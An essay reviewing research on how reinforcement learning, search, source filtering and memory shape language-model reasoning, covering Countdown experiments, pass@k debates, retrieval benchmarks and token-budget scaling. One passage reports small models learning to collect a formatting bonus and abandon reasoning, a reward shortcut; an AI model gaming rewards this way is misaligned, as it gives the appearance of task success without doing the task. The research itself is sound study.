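The puzzle was Countdown, the number game that Park and colleagues also used. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one way to reach a target of 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game takes little knowledge but a lot of searching, and answers are easy to check.

Gandhi and colleagues gave identical training to two open models with about three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

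To explain the difference, the researchers had another model count four habits in the answers:

- Checking compares a result with what the puzzle requires, for example noticing that 30 + 4 is 34 and therefore too high.
- Backtracking drops a failed approach and tries a different one.
- Setting subgoals splits the problem into steps, such as first making a small number out of 25 and 30.
- Working backwards starts from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers have to make 8.

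As Qwen improved, it checked its work and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout. Even before training, Qwen used all four habits more than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size and rarely backtracked. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until one worked.

### Adding the habits to Llama

Llama and Qwen differ in many ways, so comparing them can't by itself show that the habits caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles using chosen habits, and briefly trained Llama on 1,000 of these solutions before the reinforcement learning. When the solutions showed all four habits, Llama matched Qwen after the reinforcement learning. Solutions with only wrong final answers worked equally well, so Llama can't simply have been learning correct solutions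 from a stronger model.

In two control conditions, the examples contained either no reasoning or meaningless placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. Scores stayed at about 30% to 35%. The same examples harmed Qwen, which stopped using its habits. Extra tokens alone therefore didn't help, but the placeholder condition doesn't test how well ordinary reasoning would work without the four habits, because the model had practised writing placeholders instead.

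Another experiment gives better evidence on that point. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the habits, then had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. They trained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the pages rich in the habits, and another on the same amount of text with few of them. Both sets contained real mathematics in the same format. After reinforcement learning, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved only a little.

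### What the combinations show about synergy

Five of the example sets showed reasoning habits, and all five led to large gains. One showed backtracking alone, three paired backtracking with one of the other three habits, and one showed all four. When the examples showed all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two habits faded. Llama therefore did not need examples of every habit, which counts against a strict weakest-link rule among the four, at least on this puzzle.

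The experiment can't show whether there was synergy between the habits, because every set that included checking, subgoals or working backwards also included backtracking. Suppose a model scored 30% with neither checking nor backtracking, 55% with backtracking alone and 60% with both. If checking alone, which wasn't tested, gave 35%, the two gains would simply add up. If it gave 30%, synergy would account for five points, and if it gave 45%, the habits would partly replace each other.

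Backtracking is also hard to separate from checking. A model has to detect that an approach has failed before it can usefully abandon it, so models probably learned some checking even from the examples of "backtracking alone".

### Why the change was sudden

The jump at step 30 happened over training time, so it isn't evidence of a threshold in capacity. Suppose attempts that use a habit succeed more often, so each training step multiplies the odds of using it by 1.2. A habit that starts in 10% of attempts reaches half of them after 12 steps. One that starts in 1% takes 25 steps, and one that starts in 0.01% takes 51. In every case, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 24 steps. Use of the habit stays nearly flat, rises quickly and then levels off, and a rarer habit only rises later. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large studies have also found S-shaped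 curves for reasoning performance against the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

A real threshold can arise when a model can earn some reward through a shortcut instead of thinking. In their own Countdown experiments, Park and colleagues gave 0.1 points for a correctly formatted answer and 0.9 more if it was right. Their smaller models often learned to earn the 0.1 first and stopped writing out their reasoning. In some runs the model later started reasoning again and its score rose sharply, but in others it never resumed. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, did not adopt the shortcut.

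Suppose a quick guess always earns 0.1 for correct formatting, while an attempt with reasoning earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, because the model loses track of the format. Reasoning then earns more on average only if it is right more than 10% of the time. Training makes the model think less if its accuracy is below that level and more if it is above. This is a true threshold in how well the model reasons, but it results from the choice of reward. Reducing the format bonus to 0.01 would lower the threshold to 1%.

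Whether a run escaped the shortcut also depended on chance and the choice of training puzzles. Park and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts per puzzle from four to 16 was enough for their smallest model to escape. If a model solves a puzzle 1% of the time, it has a 4% chance of at least one success in four attempts and a 15% chance in 16. Even with 16 attempts, all three runs failed when the training puzzles left out the hardest kinds of solution. When the puzzles covered a random 30%, 40% or 50% of the kinds of solution, one, two and three of the three runs succeeded, respectively.

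Something similar may have held Llama back in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. Its 30% score is close to the score after training on placeholders, so it may be roughly what such a small model can do without searching. Once a model gets 30% right by answering directly, training will discourage a clumsy search that is right only 20% of the time. Examples of backtracking could have made Llama's searches accurate enough to beat its direct answers. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

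It also didn't vary the token budget of the finished models. Answers could have at most 1,024 tokens, and the models learned to use more of that allowance as their scores rose. We therefore can't tell from the results how much the habits change the value of extra thinking.

### How much backtracking helps

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, controlled the habit more precisely. They used a program to write solutions containing a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step. After training on these examples and then reinforcement learning, four models had these scores on Countdown:

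| Model | No wrong turns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 63% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 70% | 61% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 59% | 58% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 35% | 48% | 32% | 29% |

When the examples contained no wrong turns, Llama and the Qwen model of the same size did almost equally well. This supports the idea that Qwen's original advantage came from its habits. The scores also don't keep rising with more backtracking, which is what we would expect if the habit only had to pass some minimum level.

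Examples with no wrong turns averaged about 110 tokens and those with one averaged about 800, so length could explain part of the gain from none to one. Examples with one and three wrong turns were about equally long, so the drop between them must have another cause.

The best number of wrong turns in the training examples depended on the task. On Arc-1D, where the model has to find the rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another, examples without wrong turns worked best. On Sudoku, the models did best with five or ten wrong turns per example. But Sudoku training was unstable: Qwen2.5-3B scored 29% after examples with five wrong turns and zero after examples with one or ten. Without any examples, its reward stayed at 0.1, which is the bonus for using the right format.

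Cai and colleagues confirmed that reasoning that reaches a wrong answer can still be useful preparation. But when they paired each puzzle with the reasoning for a different one, training almost completely failed. The reasoning apparently has to be about the puzzle, even if its answer is wrong.

Backtracking can also help without reinforcement learning. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught two small Llama models to write a special marker after a bad step, which made the software return to the previous step. On Countdown, this raised accuracy by over 40% compared with training only on perfect solutions.

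The evidence outside puzzles is weaker. Cai and colleagues found that one wrong turn per example raised a very small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 21% to 26%. But in *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that checking, backtracking and similar habits contributed very little on mathematics and science problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve only after reinforcement learning. The trained model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. Given another model's step-by-step critique of its failed solutions, it corrected at least one for 55% of these questions, compared with 7% when told only that its answer was wrong. A model can tell that a Countdown attempt has failed from one line of arithmetic, but in a long mathematical argument it may never find the mistake that should make it backtrack.

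The difference between Qwen and Llama extends to mathematics. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with the base versions of both models. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama's responses grew to as many as 4,096 tokens, but the model typically gave a final answer at once and then repeated itself until it hit the limit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the difference to mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning in which developers train the model on text closer to the tasks it will practise. Llama models trained on structured reasoning text at this stage later did about as well as strong Qwen models.

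### Does the training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the sceptics' view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

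The curves can cross because training concentrates the model's successes on fewer problems. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test in a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is over 99%. If training raises that chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 problems that one original model solved less than 5% of the time and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

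These results make the training less mysterious, but the gain can still be large in practice. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a user who can't check the answers can't tell which attempt that is. So a model that reliably finds the answer in one attempt is much more useful than one that finds it somewhere in 256 attempts.

There is also evidence that training can create new abilities. Park and colleagues excluded puzzles requiring any of 15 kinds of solution from training, then gave the original and trained models 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle. The trained model correctly used three of these kinds 21, 438 and 619 times, while the original model never used them correctly. The original model occasionally used the other 12 correctly, so training may partly have strengthened very weak skills.

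Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, depending on where the model starts. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations before reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table gives their accuracy on single attempts at new combinations:

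| Model | Worked examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 6% | 45% |
| | 300 | 75% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 5% | 31% |
| | 300 | 19% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 48% |
| | 100 | 55% | 98% |
| | 300 | 96% | 99% |

When the starting score was low but above zero, reinforcement learning also greatly raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found. When the starting score was already high, most of the gain was in single-attempt success.

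Gemma improved even without worked examples, apparently because it could already solve a few of the training problems. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved six of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for the training to build on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise traces the limits of ordinary training to problems that the model never solves, so a larger training budget would probably let weaker models improve too.

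## Adding search, source filtering and memory to reasoning

A Countdown puzzle contains everything a model needs to solve it, but most research tasks require finding documents, judging which ones to believe and remembering what was in them. Herd predicted that capacities like these would improve one another, and since 2025 several groups have measured some of them in combination.

### A test for synergy

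Testing for synergy requires measuring the system with neither capacity, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks with no search tool and no memory, 20% with search, 20% with memory, and 40% with both. Adding the two separate ten-point gains would give only 30%, so the combination shows synergy on a percentage scale. It shows none on a logarithmic scale, because each capacity alone doubles the score and doubling 10% twice gives 40%.

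Other patterns look the same on every scale:

| Pattern | Neither | Search alone | Memory alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy depends on the scale | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Each is useless without the other | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Either one is enough | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the second row, neither capacity adds anything by itself, so any scale that ranks better scores higher will show synergy. The same is true when a capacity does harm alone but helps in combination. In the third row, the capacities are substitutes, so having one makes the other redundant.

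Near the top of a test, it is better to count errors than to add up score gains. If each of two capacities alone raises a score from 60% to 90%, adding their gains gives an impossible 120%. Each capacity removes three quarters of the errors, so if they work independently, the two together should leave a sixteenth of the original errors and score 97.5%.

### Easy problems with hidden facts

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can solve a problem can also find the facts it depends on. They split problems from GSM8K into a question and its separate facts, then had a model write a document around each fact, such as a receipt for flour. They put about 32,000 documents, from 7,323 problems, into one database. The agent saw only the question. Each search returned five documents, and the agent could page through up to 100. The researchers also removed the names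 from the text of 30% of the documents, so searching for the person in the question would not find everything.

The arithmetic was easy by design, because the test included only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved when it had the right documents. GPT-5 still scored about 33 points lower than it did with all the facts in the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 scored up to 80 points lower.

| Model | Correct answers | Found every relevant document | Searches per problem | Searches returning to an earlier topic |
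|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 53% | 13.3 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 52% | 10.0 | 17% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 42% | 7.2 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 25% | 2.9 | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 24% | 5.4 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 22% | 1.9 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% | 0.9 | 0% |

Finding the facts was clearly the bottleneck. Many models gave up early, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one search per problem. Some of the gap arose because models misunderstood the task. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 often asked the user for the missing facts and scored 19%. It scored 52% with a prompt that included examples.

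To see how the better models searched, Zhu and colleagues sorted the documents into 250 topics and matched each search to the nearest topic. Models that often went back to a topic after leaving it were much more accurate. Opening new topics was only weakly linked to accuracy, and models that kept searching the same topic did worse.

Going back to a topic resembles the backtracking that helped Llama with Countdown, but whether it causes the success here is less clear. Models that search more have more topics to go back to, so they will tend to return more often. In another test, the researchers told models to continue whenever they tried to stop. Kimi K2 went from about 5 searches per problem to 25, and 32% of them returned to an earlier topic, a higher share than o3's. Its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Llama 4 Scout improved from 13% to 26%, while Llama 4 Maverick fell from 20% to 13%.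 A tool designed to encourage returns raised Kimi K2 to 46%, but so did a prompt telling it to think more, even though that prompt hardly changed how often it returned.

GPT-5 gained much more from additional searches than these open models did. The hypothesis predicts this kind of difference, but comparing a few models can't show whether the benefit appears at a threshold.

Making the search easier gives a rough test of whether stronger models gain more from better search. With a database one sixteenth of the size, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 13% to 38% and o3's from 68% to 80%. Scout gained about twice as many percentage points, but o3's errors fell by 37% and Scout's by only 29%, so which model benefited more depends on how the gain is measured.

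### When the model already knows the answer

GSM-Agent's facts are invented, so no model can know them in advance. On questions about real facts, a model may already know from training much of what it would find by searching. *TILES* (2026), which tested models on business tasks, found that retrieved documents added 64 points where the model could not have known the answer, 18 points on tasks based on public information, and half a point on control tasks where no information was missing.

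A stronger model usually knows more, so it often gains less from the same documents. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that on 250 questions about nuclear fusion, retrieval raised the score of the small model Gemma 4 from 35 to about 49, and that of GPT-5.4 from 63 to about 64. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) models the interaction between training and retrieval with a smooth logarithmic term, and the resulting predictions closely match results on six tests. The fit gives no sign that retrieval suddenly becomes useful at some level of training.

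Thinking can't supply missing facts either. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), turning thinking on helped most models, especially on questions that require combining several facts. Two Qwen3 models gained nothing on short factual questions, probably because they had never learned the answers. Even where thinking helped, more of it brought diminishing returns.

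Stored knowledge also affects how agents search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Each agent had four attempts per question. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 got 45% right from stored knowledge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20%. With tools, their scores were much closer, at 73% and 70%.

In a further test, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left the misleading ones. Six models averaged 26% without search and 6% when they searched the remaining documents. More than half of their queries came from their own guesses rather than from what they had found. When four models did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. An agent that searches this way is mostly trying to confirm its guesses, and it does badly when it can't find confirmation.

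Some of the lost answers may reflect caution, since an agent might reasonably decline to give an answer it can't support. The prompt can make an agent decline much more often. The model tested in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) answered 84% of questions correctly without documents. Its accuracy was about six points lower when it was given documents and told to rely only on them. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

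*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model could answer more than 2% from memory. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both sets. High scores on older search tests therefore partly reflect memorized knowledge.

### How good do the sources have to be?

Searching can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, just as revising can. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of questions right before it searches, and a share *q* of the documents it finds are good. A good document turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *r*, and a bad document turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability *s*. Searching breaks even when the repairs, (1 − *p*)*qr*, equal the spoiled answers, *p*(1 − *q*)*s*, which happens at

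*q* = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

If good and bad documents are equally persuasive, this simplifies to *q* = *p*. A model that already gets 80% right would then need sources that are more than 80% good. Source filtering lowers the requirement by making bad documents less persuasive:

| Right before searching | Good sources needed, no filtering | Good sources needed if the model ignores 90% of bad ones |
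|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 29% |
| 95% | 95% | 66% |

As with revising, this is a true threshold, but the change around it is gradual.

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides data for checking this reasoning. The researchers gave two small models 6,828 school science questions with short snippets that were helpful, irrelevant or misleading. Both models can answer with or without thinking, so the experiment tests the effects of thinking and snippet type together.

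| Snippets | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Hunyuan-7B, no thinking | Hunyuan-7B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 96% | 70% | 83% |
| One helpful | 90% | 97% | 82% | 89% |
| One irrelevant | 86% | 95% | 73% | 83% |
| One helpful, one misleading | 86% | 93% | 74% | 83% |
| One misleading | 76% | 80% | 70% | 71% |
| Two misleading | 75% | 77% | 64% | 62% |

When half the snippets were good, they helped less as the starting score rose, and eventually hurt, as the formula predicts. Without thinking, Hunyuan gained 4.3 points from a start of 70%, and with thinking it gained 0.2 from 83%. Qwen lost 0.6 points from a start of 86% without thinking, and 3.2 from 96% with it. Half-good snippets would therefore neither help nor hurt at a starting accuracy of about 84%. By the formula, this means a good snippet was about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as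 a misleading one was to spoil a right one. Both estimates assume that the two models respond to snippets in the same way, which may not be true.

Thinking and helpful snippets showed no synergy. With neither, Hunyuan got 29.9% of questions wrong. Thinking alone cut this to 16.9%, and a helpful snippet alone cut it to 18.4%. If the two worked independently, using both would leave 10.4% wrong. The measured figure was 10.7%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 2.7%, and the measured figure was 2.9%.

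Misleading snippets removed most of the benefit of thinking. Thinking eliminated 72% of Qwen's errors with no snippets, but only 9% with two misleading ones. With two misleading snippets, Hunyuan did about one point worse when it used thinking, the only case in which thinking didn't help. Zhao and colleagues did not test finer mixtures of good and misleading snippets, which would be needed to locate the point where thinking stops helping.

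*MemoReason* (2026) varied the mixture more finely in a related experiment, replacing a growing share of the names in factual documents with fictitious ones and asking questions that required reasoning about the text. Accuracy declined as the share rose from zero towards 50%. The experiment did not test whether the models would have done better without the documents, so it doesn't show at what share the documents stop helping.

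### Search results that conflict

Zhao and colleagues wrote misleading snippets for their test, whereas *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions written so that ordinary web searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22% of the 254 questions in the larger *SealQA* set without search, but 11% when software pasted search results into its prompt. Its score fell most on questions about facts that never change, from 33% to 15%. On questions about events in 2025, which it could not have known about, its score rose from zero to 5%. These results also fit the break-even rule, since search lowered the score most where the model already knew the most.

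Finding the right page was only part of the difficulty. R1 got only 49% right even when given just the document that contained or implied the answer. Five human researchers who tried 50 of the questions averaged 39% with open web search. They averaged 50% when given five pages per question, one right and four misleading.

Weaker models also had more trouble picking out the right document among misleading ones. When the right document was placed next to the question, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 24% with 12 misleading documents to 4% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 33% to 30%.

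The evidence on longer thinking is mixed. On the 111 hardest *SealQA* questions, o3 got 13, 19 and 16 right at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while o4-mini got 7, 6 and 5. These differences are too small to show that more thinking does harm, but they don't show a steady gain either. Pham and colleagues saw similar trends with GPT-5.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in the Noise* that longer reasoning makes models perform worse when there are distractions. They took 11 existing tests and added irrelevant documents, unrelated chats or text written to look relevant. The more closely the added text resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the fewer questions they got right. However, the confusing text could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. To test whether longer reasoning itself causes errors, the experimenters would have to keep the distraction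 the same and vary the token budget.

*Lost in the Noise* reports falls in average score of up to 81%, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of average. The paper, like Fourati, uses the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score. For the model with the 81% fall, the ordinary average falls by 45%, from about 48 to 27. The effect also varies a lot by task. Text written to look relevant cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84% to 33% on one test that requires combining documents, but only from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics.

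Lee and colleagues' clearest result on combined capacities is that giving a reasoning model a search tool and a calculator improved its performance on clean tasks but reduced it on distracting ones. Because the effect changes direction, no choice of measurement scale can remove the interaction between tools and clean information. The researchers suggest that the agents treated what their tools returned as correct and carried early mistakes into later steps, much as errors led to more errors in the running-sum experiment.

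Thinking can also help a model filter its sources. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking on questions with many documents. Among the cases where thinking did better, 38% involved reconciling conflicting documents and 28% involved spotting the relevant one. The analysis left out cases where thinking did worse, so these percentages don't show how often thinking helps.

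Models can learn to filter sources better. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trained models to write a verdict on each document before answering. One of its measures, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards refusing when, and only when, the documents can't support an answer. No untrained model scored above 0.43, and every trained one scored at least 0.83.

Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for picking out the useful passage. On tests with text written to look relevant, this raised Qwen3-4B's average from 25 to 33. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to almost 32, so the extra reward accounted for little of the gain.

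### Large working memories and poor control

In psychology, working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this ability and two other executive functions, using the standard tests for working memory. The main models were six open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The models beat people easily on most of the memory tests. People can usually repeat about seven digits, and the models repeated 50 almost without error. On a test that involves checking sums while remembering a separate list of numbers, the models scored 92% to 99%, compared with about 53% for people. The models had more trouble when they had to manipulate or update the information. Their accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranged from zero to 83%, although people can typically reverse only about five digits.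 The models were roughly at human level at judging whether a letter matched the one shown a few turns earlier.

The six language models had large memories but lacked good control. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the participant has to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Healthy adults sort about 77% of cards correctly. With instructions like those given to people, the models scored 12% to 32%, below the 33% or so expected from picking one of the three rules at random. When the prompt spelled out a good strategy, the best score rose to 52%.

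The other test measured attentional control. The models had to respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours called for the opposite response, the models were right 40% to 60% of the time and people were right over 90% of the time.

Extra thinking fixed one of these weaknesses. A reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B got 91% of the conflicting letter rows right, compared with 47% for the ordinary version, although it used hundreds of tokens on a task that takes people half a second. On card sorting, the reasoning version did no better than the ordinary one, and reasoning models often reached the 30,000-token limit without answering. Ignoring a distraction in a single prompt seems much easier than tracking a rule that changes over many turns.

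Of the two capacities Herd pairs, executive function and memory, these models did not lack memory. But the tests measured recall of text already in the context window, not the episodic memory Herd had in mind. The models are also small by current standards, and newer ones may have much better control. De Langis and colleagues compared the capacities across models but did not vary them separately, so the results suggest a bottleneck but do not test for synergy.

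### What agents store and how they find it

A long-term memory is useful only if the agent can find the right entry. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested three ways of storing long conversations with three ways of searching them. They stored the conversations as raw text, as facts extracted by a model, or as a summary of each session. They searched by shared keywords, by similar meaning, or by both, with a stronger model choosing the best results. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions using the top five entries.

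| What the agent stored | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Both, with results chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 59% | 78% | 81% |
| Extracted facts | 49% | 72% | 77% |
| Session summaries | 63% | 70% | 73% |

The search method mattered most, with the best scoring 20 points higher on average than the worst. Raw text, which takes no model calls to prepare, did best with both of the better methods.

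The table also shows a real interaction. Storing raw text instead of summaries lowered the score by four points with keyword search but raised it by eight with the best search. Starting from summaries and keyword search, switching to raw text alone loses 3.5 points and improving the search alone gains 10.6, so making both changes would give 69.8% if their effects simply added. The actual score was 81.1%. Because storing raw text went from harmful to helpful, this counts as synergy on any scoring scale. A likely reason is that a summary packs many keywords into one entry but leaves out details that a better search could have found.

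GPT-5-mini had a relevant entry but still failed on only 4% to 8% of questions, while failures to retrieve enough information ranged from 11% to 46%. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp*, however, ignored most of the evidence they found. Recalling a detail from a conversation is much simpler than recognising one clue in a long web search, so the main difficulty probably shifts from finding information to using it as the task gets harder. Yuan, Su and Yao tested only one model on one set of conversations, and summaries would look better if the raw text did not fit into the context window.

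Stored experience can mislead an agent as well. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) found that retrieving similar past cases helped coding agents, but an agent that blindly followed the steps of an old case could repeat that case's mistakes. In *Lost in the Noise*, three methods for improving the context, including ones that keep notes or an external memory, gave little protection against distractions. The model that wrote the notes was also easily distracted and sometimes discarded information the task required, so a memory that depends on poor filtering will retain bad material.

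### Does reasoning make search more useful?

A 2025 essay on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argued that reasoning was the innovation that made search and other tools "far more functional" in language models. If so, search should help reasoning models much more than other models. The published *SealQA* scores allow a rough test of this with two small OpenAI models that have the same knowledge cutoff and use ChatGPT's built-in search.

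The researchers had picked the hardest 111 questions because GPT-4.1 mini and several other models failed them, which would bias the comparison. The scores on the full set imply these results for the remaining 143:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason before answering | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 25% | 75% |

Neither the newer model nor the search tool made much difference alone, but together they tripled the score. This is the strongest sign of synergy in any of these experiments, and it is very close to each capacity being useless without the other.

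The comparison still has serious weaknesses. GPT-5 mini differs from GPT-4.1 mini in much more than reasoning, and OpenAI may have trained it more heavily to use search. The questions and answers were already online when Pham and colleagues ran the test, so GPT-5 mini could have found them. The remaining questions were also ones that some of the earlier models had failed to answer correctly.

Reasoning brought much smaller gains without well-integrated search. OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b rose only from 11% to 17% on the full set when software pasted search results into its prompt. GPT-4.1 gained more than five points from built-in search but nothing from pasted results. As in the experiments on combined skills, using two abilities together may be a separate skill.

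Having a search tool can help a model even on questions where it doesn't search. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model could look up material while solving 500 mathematics problems. Its searches corrected 25 answers and made 25 others wrong, for no net gain, yet overall accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers think the rise came from the model stopping to decide whether it needed help. If they are right, some of the benefit that other experiments attribute to search may come from extra thinking.

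The pairs tested interact in very different ways. Reasoning and built-in search probably reinforce each other, and so do tools and clean information. Thinking and helpful snippets had independent effects, while stored knowledge and search were largely substitutes. In GSM-Agent and the conversation-memory tests, the bottleneck was finding facts, and in the card-sorting test it was adapting to new rules. None of these experiments varied search, filtering and memory together, or measured how the benefit of a larger token budget changes as all three improve.

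## Larger token budgets across model generations

Newer models should gain more than older ones from the same increase in token budget if they are better at searching, remembering and judging their own work, and if these abilities make extra thinking more useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that newer models did gain more on some kinds of task, but that there was little difference on others. Successive models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show which ability is responsible.

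### Seven tests at large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave five tests to six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They added AISI's existing results on two hacking tests, which covered some of the same models and others up to Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026, bringing the total to 12 models.

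TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria. One hacking test is a set of 71 security puzzles. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

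Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, or 50 to 100 million on the hacking tests. When the text in the context window passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five main tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other half, the model received feedback on whether the answer was right, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench. Runs also ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer in different words.

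The table compares each test's usual published budget with the largest budget in the study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming log-linear returns.

| Test | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
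| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software tests as having little headroom beyond the usual budget. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because the budget rose by only a third, and all six models' scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. Gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of 11.0 around that average.

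Some of these gains came from letting the model submit more than once. Further submissions raised the success rate over the first submission by between 6 percentage points (FrontierMath) and 17 (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't.

### What the newer models gained

To compare generations, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget where it began to succeed to the point where its curve flattened. On the security puzzles, newer models almost always had steeper curves. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the reported correlations imply that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs on each. A random ordering of six models would reach at least 12 about 7% of the time. The count was 9 of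 15 on SWE-Bench Pro, 8 on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 on HealthBench, close to what chance would give.

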